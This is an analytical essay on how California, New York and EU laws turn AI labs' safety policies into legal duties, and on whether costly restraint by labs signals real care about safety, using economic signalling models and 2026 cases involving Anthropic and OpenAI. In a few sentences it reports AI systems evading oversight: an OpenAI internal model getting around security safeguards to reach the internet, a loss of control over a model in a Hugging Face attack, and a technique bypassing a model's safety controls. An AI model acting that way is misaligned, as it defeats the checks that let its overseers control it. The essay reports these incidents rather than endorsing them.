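To sue successfully over an abandoned promise, investors would have to show that it was misleading when the company made it, for instance because executives had already decided to drop the safeguard. Companies can also limit their legal exposure by wording promises carefully. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but making the rest of its pacing plan depend on the whole industry. General claims to care about safety are usually too vague to sue over.

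Statements of fact, including warnings, are riskier. In a 2023 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A lab might face the same claim if it warns that its models "could" break into other companies' systems when it knows that one already has.

Securities law protects investors, so it won't necessarily protect the public. If Anthropic dropped an expensive safeguard and its share price rose, its shareholders would have no loss to recover. They would be more likely to sue after an accident. The listing therefore gives Anthropic a strong new reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but a weaker one to keep them.

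Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Once such a company is listed, shareholders who care about safety gain a limited way to enforce that duty. Holders of $2 million in shares can sue, although courts give directors wide discretion.

### How three laws turn a policy into a duty

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
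|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue limit | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must they follow their own policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the code; others must show that they comply with the Act in another way |
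| May they rewrite it? | Yes, if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but they must send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, and must still reduce systemic risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

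New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that Illinois has a similar framework. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code in 2025, but the AI Act behind it still binds Meta.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's is $1 million, which the company takes in every 26 minutes. The California bill originally allowed $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis, which is still less than five hours' revenue.

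SB 53 leaves the content of the policy largely to the company. The policy must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. As Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, put it, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The policy also need not cover models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer. Going by what Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December, that leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

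The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law for a different reason. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Pho reported that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

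In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. It promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI then released three models, including Astra, without publishing any tiers, an alleged violation of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

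If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would raise the maximum to $12 million. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. The title page of his November complaint cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53, perhaps because those laws let a court order changes, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

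OpenAI did test the three models under its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy that contains its promise to halt. Anthropic also keeps two documents. It describes its scaling policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so the legal duty to follow a published policy may not cover the scaling policy, which is the document most people have read. But SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage catastrophic risks, and a judge could decide that a scaling policy fits that definition whatever the lab calls it. Either way, the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

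### A lab drops a safeguard next month

Imagine that all three laws cover a publicly traded lab with $20 billion in revenue. The lab spends $200 million a year on computing power to run a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It has promised to keep the classifier in both its voluntary policy and its legal framework. On January 4, 2027, the chief executive decides to switch it off on February 1. The board will meet on January 20.

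| Mechanism | If the lab rewrites its policies openly | If it switches the classifier off secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Reveals the change by February 1 | Shows nothing |
| Staff | May delay it by protesting | May reveal it to the board, the state or the press |
| Board | Can stop it on January 20 | Can stop it only after finding out |
| Outside reviewers | Can criticise it in their next report | May reveal it months later |
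| Contracts | Can stop it if a big enough customer has required the classifier | Same, once the customer finds out |
| Consumer-protection and securities law | Leave little to sue over | Allow large claims after exposure |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Reveal it by early March | Allow fines for breaking the framework |
| EU AI Act | AI Office learns of it by January 27 and can later demand a remedy | Allows a fine of up to $600 million |

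If the lab is open about the change, only its board and customers are likely to stop the change before February 1. The justification California requires isn't due until March 3, thirty days after the switch-off. The EU's regulators would know before then, and they can eventually require a company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. But they would first have to investigate, which would probably take longer than a month.

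The secret route exposes the lab to far more penalties, though they may still not deter it. If the lab has a 10% chance of being caught in a year, the expected cost is $100,000 for one maximum California fine and $60 million for the maximum EU fine. Both are below the $200 million the lab saves. The EU fine alone would outweigh the saving only if the chance of detection were above one third. Claims by investors could change this calculation. So could staff, since many engineers work on a classifier of this size and would notice that it was off.

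### Does legal force make labs promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own policy has a reason to write a modest one. Suppose a lab voluntarily promises six weeks of testing before each release. It keeps the promise for three of four releases but tests the fourth for only two weeks, so the average is five. If the law then punishes broken promises, the lab might promise only three weeks. If it also tests for only three, the average falls by two weeks and the public is probably worse off.

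But the lab may keep testing for six weeks when it has time and treat three as the minimum. Its average then rises slightly, to 5.25 weeks, and its most rushed release gets three weeks of testing instead of two. Outsiders also learn of a minimum they can rely on. Williams and Freund prefer honesty to commitments that a company won't keep, which supports this side of the argument, although they were discussing a voluntary policy.

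The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it mostly cited competitors and the difficulty of the safeguards. A lab that keeps a separate compliance document can put its cautious promises there and its ambitious ones elsewhere. However, OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control, which is not a category in its voluntary framework. This is probably because the EU's code requires signatories to assess the same four kinds of risk that OpenAI listed.

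A legal minimum is the best answer to the worry that labs will make only modest promises, because a lab doesn't set the minimum and can't lower it. SB 53 sets such a minimum for reporting but not for safeguards. A firm requirement also isn't worth much by itself, since a lab could publish every report on time, as the law requires, and still release a dangerous model.

Lawmakers could also make policies harder to abandon without deciding what they should contain. If SB 53 required 90 days' notice before a lab weakened a safeguard, the lab in the example could not switch off its classifier until April 4. Its staff, customers and regulators would have three months to object while the classifier was still running. Changes that strengthen safeguards would need no notice, so the lab could still respond quickly to a new danger.

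## When does costly restraint reveal something about a lab?

Outsiders can't directly see whether a lab's leaders would put safety ahead of profit if nobody could force them to, so they have to judge by what the lab gives up. Expensive restraint, such as delaying a finished model, is evidence that a lab cares about safety only if a lab that cared less would probably have found it too expensive. Economists call such restraint a costly signal, and the standard account of costly signals is based on the job market.

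### From diplomas to delayed models

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. In his example, the less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer, the more productive ones are worth 2, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else, believing that is what they are worth.

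Getting the education therefore raises an applicant's wage by 1. The less productive applicants won't get it if *y*\* is more than 1. The more productive ones pay only *y*\*/2, so they will get it as long as *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the applicants perfectly and confirms what the employer believed. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) calls this a separating equilibrium, because each type of person sends a different signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the employer learns nothing from it.

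In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two labs have each finished a model and could delay its release by ten weeks to work on its safety. Each lab would lose $550 million in sales by waiting. The indifferent lab counts only its own losses from an accident, so the safety work is worth $50 million to it. The careful lab also counts harm to other people, so the work is worth $350 million to it. The net cost of the delay is $500 million for the indifferent lab and $200 million for the careful one.

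Suppose that outsiders treat a lab that delays as careful, and that their trust is worth $300 million to it in customers, staff and political goodwill. The delay separates the two labs because

cost to the careful lab < benefit of being believed < cost to the indifferent lab,

or 200 < 300 < 500. The result changes if trust becomes less or more valuable.

| Benefit of being believed | Careful lab's net gain from delaying | Indifferent lab's net gain from delaying | Who delays? |
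|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$100 million | −$400 million | Neither |
| $300 million | $100 million | −$200 million | Only the careful lab |
| $1 billion | $800 million | $500 million | Both |

In the last row, the delay costs both labs as much as before, but outsiders learn nothing from it. Spence similarly observed that if education pays too well relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. The more that investors, customers and governments reward labs for seeming safe, the more a lab has to give up to show that it is safe.

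A careful lab could respond by waiting longer. In the example, each week of delay costs it $20 million and costs the indifferent lab $50 million. When trust is worth $300 million, any delay between 6 and 15 weeks separates the labs. When trust is worth $1 billion, the delay has to be between 20 and 50 weeks. Waiting longer than the minimum costs more without separating the labs any better. The careful lab must also be able to choose a delay within the range. If trust is worth $300 million and the only possible delays are 4 weeks and 20 weeks, the indifferent lab would copy the short one and the careful lab couldn't justify the long one.

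Spence also described requirements that reveal nothing because everyone meets them. If employers assume the worst of anyone without a diploma, and diplomas are easy enough to get, all applicants will get one. Publishing a scaling policy may be becoming this sort of requirement for frontier labs, since a lab looks bad without one but doesn't look much better than its competitors for having one.

Spence assumed that job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, but the few frontier AI labs deal with the same governments and customers year after year. A lab can therefore lose more than an applicant if it is caught pretending, and outsiders can compare each new act of restraint with the lab's record.

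### How much should a delay change anyone's mind?

Real signals seldom separate labs perfectly, so outsiders have to think in probabilities. Suppose they initially give a lab a 30% chance of being careful. They think a careful lab would delay its model with probability 0.9 and an indifferent lab with probability 0.3. If the lab does delay, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is careful:

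(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

The delay nearly doubles the probability that the lab is careful but leaves plenty of doubt. If the lab releases the model on time, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.52, or about 6%. An on-time release is stronger evidence here than a delay, because careful labs rarely release on time.

How much a delay should change the estimate that a lab is careful depends on how much more likely a careful lab is to delay than an indifferent one. Here it is three times as likely, so the estimate rises from 30% to 56%. If both kinds of lab would delay with probability 0.9, the estimate stays at 30%, however much money they lose. A second delay under the original assumptions would raise it from 56% to 79%, but only if an indifferent lab's possible reasons for delaying were independent each time. A lab with a long lead over its competitors could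 delay twice without falling behind, so the second delay would add much less.

### What can a lab say for free?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it just as easily whether or not it is true. Sobel explains that cheap talk fails to inform listeners when every type of speaker wants the same response. All job applicants want the higher wage, so they would all make any cheap-talk claim that earned it, and employers would learn to ignore the claim. "We take safety seriously" has the same weakness, because careful and indifferent labs both want people to trust them.

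But speakers and listeners often agree in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who advises a decision-maker with somewhat different preferences. In the model, the expert reports only a rough category, and communication is more informative the closer their preferences are.

Suppose a lab knows how risky its model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk, and the lab wants them 10 points laxer. The regulator can't trust a precise number, because a lab whose model has a risk of 62 would report 52. It can believe a report of "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 70. It sets strictness at 35, the average of 0 and 70, when it hears "low", and at 85 when it hears "high". A lab whose model is exactly at 70 wants rules at 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Labs with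 less risky models prefer to say "low" and labs with riskier ones prefer to say "high", so both reports are honest.

If the lab wanted rules only 2 points laxer than the regulator did, it could credibly use up to five categories to report risk. If it wanted them 25 points laxer or more, it couldn't credibly tell the regulator anything. A lab's statements about risk are therefore most useful when an accident would hurt the lab about as much as the public. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) likewise rejected both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient results.

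Sobel describes work showing that, under some conditions, a speaker can credibly say which of two quantities is larger even if nobody would believe a figure for either. For example, a lab that always wants lighter regulation might still be believed when it says its model is more dangerous in biology than in cyberattacks.

A lab can also offer proof, which needn't require much sacrifice if it has nothing to hide. Suppose three labs have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30 that they can publish but can't fake. If none publishes, outsiders assume an average of 60, so the lab with 90 gains by publishing. Outsiders then assume an average of 45 for the other two, so the lab with 60 publishes too. The lab with 30 can stay silent, but outsiders can now infer its score.

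Sobel's example of a pianist suggests a limit on what a lab can prove about its model. A pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but she can't prove that she plays no better, because she might have been playing badly on purpose. Similarly, it is easier to show by testing that a model can help make a weapon than to show that it can't. A lab that wants to prove its model harmless therefore has to convince outsiders that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

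### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists adapted these ideas to explain how governments make threats and promises believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by taking a position that their own public will punish them for abandoning. They face this punishment, called an audience cost, only if they back down. They sink costs by spending money at once, for example to mobilise troops.

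The distinction affects what a lab does after it sends the signal. Suppose a lab has publicly promised to wait for outside tests, and releasing its model early would be worth $400 million. It will wait if breaking the promise would cost it $600 million in lost customers and staff, but release the model early if breaking the promise would cost only $100 million. The lab avoids this cost if it keeps the promise, whereas a lab that has spent $600 million on a testing centre won't get the money back whether or not it waits. The spending may reveal that the lab cares about testing, but doesn't by itself give it a new reason to wait.

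In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A lab that ties its hands takes a comparable risk, since it may have to hold back while a careless competitor goes ahead. Fearon admitted that his model doesn't explain why real leaders sometimes bluff. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) partly explains it. Mobilising an army costs money and also makes victory more likely, and bluffing becomes possible when one action has both effects.

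*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) pointed out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms. In 2023 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, applied all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When does the sender pay? | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's example for AI |
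|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

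CSET's examples don't show by themselves that a signal works. Interpretable models might be easier to repair and to sell to cautious customers, which would let a lab recover its investment. But if they are simply better products, a lab indifferent to safety would invest in them too. With installment costs, a lab that promises five years of monitoring could also stop paying after two. Quek noted that a sender may then need to tie its hands as well, for example by signing a contract that penalises it for stopping.

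A deposit is a purer example of a reducible cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its ideas is for the government to put assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment. A lab could make a similar deposit, rather like the house buyer in Schelling's example who bets that he won't raise his offer. If the lab would lose $600 million by releasing a model early, it would have a reason to wait even if its customers didn't care whether it did.

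### Do people believe costly signals?

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each person read about one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

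| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Rise from cost 0 to cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

A small cost made the threat significantly more credible only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat (a reducible cost). For the other three mechanisms, the low-cost signal scored slightly below the free one, though these differences could easily be chance. Quek thought a small signal might look half-hearted. A high cost clearly increased credibility for sunk and reducible costs, and somewhat increased it for tying hands. For installment costs, the increase over the free signal wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.147).

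Reducible costs look best in this experiment partly because they started from the lowest score. When the cost was 0 for all four threats, their average ratings still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek had worded the mechanism. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a lab should choose a deposit over a public promise, especially since the participants were judging a threat of war rather than a company's promise to hold back.

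The experiment measured only whether people believe a signal, not whether they are right to. A game Quek published in 2016 tested both. Players randomly given strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal did carry information. But their opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not they saw a costly signal. A free threat succeeded 51% of the time with an online sample and 56% of the time with students and others at MIT. A lab could therefore make a real sacrifice without persuading anyone, and it could persuade many people with a free statement.

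Other experiments have been more encouraging. Quek reports that in survey experiments by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, both sinking costs and tying hands improved credibility, and that in one of these studies top decision-makers responded much as the general public did. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Takei's result is more relevant to labs than most of this research because an assurance, like a safety promise, is a commitment not to do something.

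The historical record gives less support to audience costs. Quek quotes Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on tied hands, argues that leaders usually avoid tying their hands to stay flexible. If careful labs value flexibility too, a lab's refusal to bind itself is only weak evidence that it is indifferent to safety. A lab that does bind itself has given up flexibility that its peers evidently want to keep.

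### Why a high price isn't enough

The job-market example assumes that both types gain equally from being believed. Patell and Guest argue that this assumption can be badly wrong when the prize is powerful AI. An aggressive state that pretends to be restrained gains time to acquire an overwhelming advantage and then use it, so it may value trust more than a restrained state does. If both types pay the same sunk cost, the aggressive one will always be willing to copy the signal.

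The same problem could arise with the two labs. Suppose that trust is still worth $300 million to the careful lab but is worth $700 million to the indifferent one, which plans to use a period of light regulation to take risks that the careful lab wouldn't. The indifferent lab now makes a net gain of $200 million by delaying, even though the delay costs it $500 million. Outsiders therefore have to consider how much each kind of lab could gain from their trust, as well as how much the signal costs.

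The stakes can also grow after the lab sends the signal. A lab might give up $500 million this year and then face a decision worth $50 billion three years later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Audience costs are especially vulnerable to it, because a state that no longer needs its partners has little reason to fear their disapproval. A lab far ahead of everyone else might likewise worry less about losing customers or staff. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when doing so seemed to benefit the country. A lab's shareholders may be just as forgiving of a profitable breach.

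Patell and Guest's type shift problem is that intentions can change, because new people take over or power changes those who have it. A lab whose founders accepted a costly delay in 2026 could have different managers and owners by 2029. Evidence about the founders' motives would then be out of date, but a binding contract would still apply to the new managers and owners.

Even if costly restraint showed perfectly how much a lab cares about safety, it wouldn't show whether the lab's safeguards work. A lab that cares about safety could give up $500 million for ten weeks of testing and still miss the flaw that causes an accident.

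### Other reasons to hold back

Spence remarked in a footnote that the cost of a signal can fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so the signal may be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A delay may therefore be better evidence of something other than care, such as a lead over competitors. A lab that is six months ahead will lose few customers during a ten-week wait. Suppose the delay costs this lab $250 million in sales instead of $550 million, and the other figures stay the same. The net cost to an indifferent leader is then $200 million, so it will delay if trust is worth $300 million. A careful leader would gain $100 million from waiting even if nobody noticed.

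Outsiders can infer from such a delay that the lab probably has a lead, but not that it is careful. A similar delay by a lab with a competitor close behind is better evidence of care because the lab gives up more by waiting. But outsiders often don't know how far ahead a lab is, and the lab may have reasons to exaggerate or hide its lead.

Holding back a new model can cost a lab even less revenue if the lab lacks the chips to serve it, since it would have sold little of the model anyway. The lab may still describe the delay as a safety measure. The same is true if the product isn't finished. A lab may also delay because its lawyers are worried, or because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is.

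These explanations account for part of the 0.3 probability that an indifferent lab would delay. Suppose one model in five runs into an obstacle, such as a chip shortage, that would delay it at any lab. Suppose also that without an obstacle, careful labs delay 87.5% of the time and indifferent ones 12.5%. These figures produce the original probabilities of 0.9 for careful labs and 0.3 for indifferent ones. They also show how much outsiders could learn by investigating why a lab delayed.

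| What outsiders learn about a delayed model | Probability that the lab is careful |
|---|---|
| Only that the lab delayed it | 56% |
| An obstacle would have delayed it anyway | 30% |
| There was no such obstacle | 75% |

Ruling out practical obstacles to release is therefore almost as informative as seeing the delay. An auditor could confirm that the model was finished and that the lab had enough chips to run it. Outsiders without access can look at when the delay ends. If the lab releases its model the week a competitor catches up, or when a new data centre opens, safety probably wasn't the main reason for waiting. A release soon after a safeguard passes a test announced in advance is more consistent with the lab having waited for safety reasons, although a lab could schedule the test to suit its commercial plans.

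CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. For example, an official might admire a lab for giving up $500 million that its managers had already written off.

### What can a lab reveal by asking for limits on others?

A lab's request for a law is mostly talk, since the lab stays free until the law passes. But a proposal to limit others can still reveal something about the lab that makes it. Sobel's condition for informative talk is that different types of speaker want different outcomes, and a proposal that would hurt the lab making it can meet this condition.

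Suppose a lab asks the government to ban sales of advanced AI services to a certain country. The burden would fall mainly on buyers there and on a competitor that earns most of its revenue from them. The lab would lose $100 million of its own sales and gain $30 million because the competitor would be weaker. The ban would leave the lab $70 million worse off, so the lab would want it only if it valued the extra security at more than that. If weakening the competitor were worth $130 million instead, a lab that cared only about profit would also want the ban, so we couldn't tell from the request whether the lab valued security.

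Asking for the ban still costs a lab little if its support would barely change the ban's chances. But if its support would raise those chances by 40 percentage points, perhaps because the lab had been the ban's main opponent, a profit-seeking lab would lose $28 million on average by asking. A lab that asks anyway probably wants something besides profit, though that could be an advantage for its own country rather than safety.

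## Has restraint by AI labs worked as a credible signal?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave up money or time in 2026 and said they did so for safety. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms comes closest to meeting the separating condition, which requires that an act be worth the sacrifice to a careful lab but not to an indifferent one. The other cases are harder to interpret, either because outsiders couldn't check how much the lab had given up or because an indifferent lab might have done the same. Rivals have usually endorsed Anthropic's restraint or adopted a weaker version of it.

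### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between and took the lead in a new market. In a 2023 study of costly signals, CSET interpreted the delay as a sign that Anthropic would accept a commercial loss to avoid hurrying its competitors.

That reading is open to dispute, because a signal's credibility depends on what a lab expects to lose, and nobody in mid-2022 knew how popular ChatGPT would be. A lab indifferent to safety, with few chips and an unpolished product, might have waited too. Anthropic didn't publicly explain the delay until March 2023, as it was starting to release Claude, so nobody could check its reasons during the delay.

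OpenAI was also holding back a model for much of the same period. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on the same day as Claude. Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation, but launched a public chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Once a competitor has a product, the same concern for reputation that led a lab to wait can lead it to hurry.

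### A model for selected customers

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave up revenue from everyone else, but withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also brought it a great deal of publicity. If Anthropic was also short of chips, it would have had to ration access anyway.

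Outsiders could easily see that the public had no access to the model, and the selected organisations could judge whether it was as capable as Anthropic claimed. It was much harder to tell whether a lab indifferent to safety would have released it, because such a lab might also have held back for fear of being sued after the first big attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have reacted to the same danger, although OpenAI seemed to follow Anthropic within days. Claw Times, a news site, reported that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for selected partners. The product built on Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI had launched in February, before Anthropic announced its restrictions, with $10 million in credits for vetted organisations. Axios initially reported that OpenAI was staggering the release of a new model, then corrected its headline.

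In June the US government forced a much more drastic restriction on Anthropic. According to The Next Web, an order covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, so the company had to disable two models for every customer. The government was worried about a technique for bypassing the safety controls of one of the models, Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities, and sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate. The shutdown may have cost Anthropic more than restricting Mythos did, but it isn't evidence of the company's motives because any lab would have had to obey.

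### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. By February 2026 it wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

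The $200 million is a poor measure of what the refusal cost Anthropic. It was the contract's maximum value, so Anthropic might have earned far less. But the label could lead other government suppliers to drop Claude, and those losses might be much larger than the contract. Anthropic could hope to gain some customers and recruits who disliked the Pentagon's terms, though a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to start a dispute with its own government to attract them.

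Outsiders also had unusually good evidence that the sacrifice was real. They usually have only the lab's word for what it gave up, but here the penalty came from the other party to the dispute, which had no wish to make Anthropic look good.

The case also suggests what another lab would have done. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Atlas Daily described the deal as leaving broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens, but Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If he was right, OpenAI may have believed it could protect much the same limits without losing the contract, so signing doesn't prove that it was indifferent to them.

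Even a clear signal may not show the quality an observer cares about. Anthropic showed that it would accept losses to restrict how a government used its models, but in the same week it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Kaplan's explanation that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic's refusal to lift limits on government use was therefore poor evidence that it would also stop training a dangerous model.

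### Letting evaluators in

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

For Anthropic, the larger drawback of embedded evaluators may be what they publish, and the first big report was a partial test of this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that METR's November finding of a large speedup in Anthropic's research raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and led to calls for regulation. A lab indifferent to safety would have had good reason to keep such a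 finding to itself. But METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors might have been pleased to learn that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before.

Anthropic also limited what readers could check. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. They have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence it could not discuss, so METR's independence matters a lot.

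Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubted METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR had too few people for the job. These are fair objections to treating METR like a bank supervisor, but they are weaker objections to using its reports as evidence, because METR discloses both the ties and the redactions, and readers can discount its conclusions accordingly.

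OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's employee-like access, and the company announced its first four assessors 65 days later. The terms differ for each, as these three show:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR is assessing misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
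- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

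These limits make an embarrassing discovery less likely, so the arrangement carries less risk for OpenAI and reveals less about it. Apollo's right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work partly makes up for this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Outsiders could then learn something from a refusal, just as they can from a lab's decision to keep its safety score secret.

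Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House Accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He was glad the evaluations were happening at all, and with credible partners, but hoped OpenAI was not quietly replacing the pledge with something smaller.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

On November 30, Amodei announced three more acts of restraint by Anthropic in his second essay on pacing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help improve future models. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

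Anthropic's first step was to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, though some reports described it as a delay to a model's release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that Anthropic's current products would remain available, and that the reassigned staff came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that advance the frontier. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Anthropic had also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted clusters of computers to make its models harder to steal.

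Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead gives up nearly half of it by waiting six weeks, but less if its competitors have been waiting too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

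ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45. This doesn't show that the delay did the company no financial harm, because investors had other news to consider, including a paper on how Anthropic's models could break encryption. If investors did reward Anthropic for waiting, the delay is weaker evidence that it cares about safety, since a lab indifferent to safety would want the same reward.

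### Two or three days

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate how much the first two steps would delay dangerous AI. The table lists their median estimates alongside what Anthropic would probably lose.

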